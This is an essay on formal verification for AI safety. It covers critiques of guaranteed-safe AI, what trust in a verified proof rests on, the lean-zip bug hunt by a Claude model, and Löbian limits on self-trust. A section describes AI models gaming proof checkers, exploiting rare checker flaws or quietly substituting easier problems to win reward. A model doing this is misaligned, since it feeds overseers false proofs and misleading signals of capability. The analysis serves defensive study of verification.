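In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems. Their approach needs a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a full proof or a proven limit on the probability of harm. They argue that tests alone cannot support high confidence, because testers may miss serious failures and an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

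In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate and that the verifier is sound. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the proposal, calls the talk one of the two most substantial critiques.

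Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection about the world model. They answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, but using a model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They add that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can plan reliably in the real world, in which case sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weaker than the others, because an AI system's model might be accurate but not open to human inspection. Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to understand. They suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviour instead, but the wider the range, the harder it is to prove anything useful.

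In their own example, confidence depends heavily on the model's accuracy. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a confidence of (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in 10,000 and n is 10,000, that is only about 37 per cent, even if the proof is flawless.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, launched a programme in this area under Dalrymple. ARIA originally wanted it to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now describes a narrower focus on mathematical tools and their use in cybersecurity, and attributes the change to rapid progress in AI.

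### Four things to trust

Someone who relies on a verified result is trusting four separate things:

| Object of trust | What might be wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The logic | Its axioms lead to a contradiction or a false theorem | Martin-Löf's type theory of 1971 |
| The checking program | It accepts steps that the logic does not allow | The misplaced check in cvc5 |
| The specification | The proven statement is not what the user needs | A proof about one part of a program |
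| The match between model and world | The real system differs from the one in the proof | Rounding in a deployed network |

A failed search for contradictions in a theory tests only whether its logic is consistent, and a consistent system can still have false theorems. A failed search for a proof of False in a proof assistant mainly tests the checking program. Neither search tests the specification or whether the model matches the world. Someone could be certain that Lean has no proof of False and still have no reason to think that a Lean theorem about an aircraft describes the aircraft.

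In a 2026 case, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved in Lean that it works correctly. One of the main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data of less than a gigabyte returns the original data. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author had a Claude model attack the program for a weekend. The author had removed the theorems and documentation, in case the model gave up early on learning that the code was verified.

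In more than 105 million test runs, the model found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside it. A small malicious archive could crash lean-zip's archive reader, which used the file size stated in the archive without checking it. Nobody had proved anything about that part of the program. The same kind of file could trigger an error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. This error was present in all versions of Lean 4 up to a build of 11 April 2026. It violated the proofs' assumption that the runtime's behavior matches Lean's definitions.

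No search for contradictions in Lean's logic would have found either bug, and a perfect kernel would not have prevented them. The compression theorem is also weaker than it may seem. Two functions that left the data unchanged would satisfy it, and it does not cover files from other sources. Even so, the result counts in favour of verification, since both bugs were in parts the proofs did not cover.

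### When something is trying to get proofs accepted

Most evidence that proof checkers are reliable comes from people who wanted correct proofs. An AI model trained or prompted to get proofs accepted may instead look for anything the checker will accept. Often the easiest way to do this doesn't involve exploiting a flaw in the checker. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that models sometimes replace a problem with an easier one without showing that the two are equivalent. When this happens, the proof is valid but the specification is wrong.

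Flaws in the checker are another route, as the Lean bugs of July 2026 showed. Suppose a checker has a flaw that an honest proof runs into once in a billion times. After ten million honest proofs, the chance that anyone has met the flaw is only about 1 per cent, so years of use without a problem barely raise a user's confidence that the checker has no such flaw. A flaw this rare hardly affects honest users, but it matters a great deal when a model can make millions of attempts and receives a reward whenever one succeeds.

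Such a model also changes how likely an accepted proof is to be genuine. Suppose that on a set of very hard problems, one attempt in 1,000 gives a genuine proof and one in 10,000 gives a false proof that is accepted because of a flaw. About 9 per cent of the accepted proofs are then false. If training raises the rate of accepted false proofs to one in 100 and leaves the rate of genuine ones unchanged, about 91 per cent of the accepted proofs are false. The checker has not changed, and a user who sees only the number of accepted proofs might think the model has become much better at mathematics.

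An AI system's attempts to exploit a proof checker can provide useful evidence about the checker if someone can tell when they succeed. Testers could mix statements they know to be false in with the real problems, so that any accepted proof of one would expose a flaw. If a capable model tried hard to prove thousands of these statements and failed, that would be much stronger evidence that the checker is sound than the same number of honest proofs. Without such statements, a successful attack may look just like a valid proof, so the absence of reported errors is only weak evidence.

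### Löb's theorem and trust in one's own proofs

An AI system might also have to decide whether to trust proofs that it, or a system it builds, will find later. Martin Löb proved a theorem in 1955 that limits how far it can do so:

*Let T be a formal system with enough arithmetic. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.*

The proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and let T′ be T with the added axiom "not φ". Then T′ proves that T does not prove φ. T′ also proves that a contradiction in T′ would give a proof of φ in T, so T′ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T′ is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ.

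So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if it already proves φ. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies this to an agent that acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe. The agent's task is to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can establish that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe, but not which actions those will be. To approve the successor, it must prove in T that every action T proves safe is safe, and by Löb's theorem it cannot. The agent therefore cannot approve even an exact copy of itself.

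An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system. Let T₁ be T with the added axiom Con(T), which states that T is consistent, let T₂ be T₁ with the added axiom Con(T₁), and so on. Suppose a program is safe if it never enters a forbidden state. A consistent system proves only true statements of this form, so an agent that uses T₁ can trust proofs of safety in T. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve a chain of 100 successors, but each has to use a weaker system than the one before.

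Allowing an agent to trust itself more freely causes a different problem, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. An agent has to press a button at some point, and it does not matter when. It proves that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job to the successor. The successor and every later one reason the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

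An agent that acts on high probability does not need a proof that T is consistent. If it is 99.9 per cent confident that T is consistent, it can be at least that confident that no successor using T will ever wrongly prove that a program avoids a forbidden state. This holds for 100 generations as well as for one, because all of them rely on the consistency of T. Errors in the world model, however, can accumulate over generations. If each generation had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a serious error in its model, the chance that all 100 avoided one would be about 90 per cent.

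The agent may not need the full statement Con(T). A bounded consistency claim is enough if the successor's proofs are limited in length and its programs in running time, just as a bounded claim is enough for someone applying a theorem to one particular number. A logical inductor eventually assigns high probability to such claims. Failed searches can support trust in them, but only as far as the searches cover contradictions of the relevant length.

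### What a report of a failed search should include

To use a failed search as evidence, a reader needs to estimate its miss probability for the errors that matter to them. A useful report would therefore state:

- **The target.** This includes the exact version and settings of the program, and which of the four objects of trust the search was meant to test.
- **What would have counted as a success.** A proof of False, a false certificate and a crash are different findings.
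- **The searcher and the effort.** For an AI model, readers need to know its version, its instructions and hints, its tools, the computing time and the number of attempts.
- **Results on planted errors.** Readers need to know what kinds of error the testers planted and how many the searcher missed.
- **Cases without a verdict.** A verifier that ran out of time on most of the tests has not passed them.
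- **Shared parts.** If the search used more than one checker, the report should list any libraries or copied code they have in common.
- **All the searches.** These include partial successes and attempts that the researchers abandoned.
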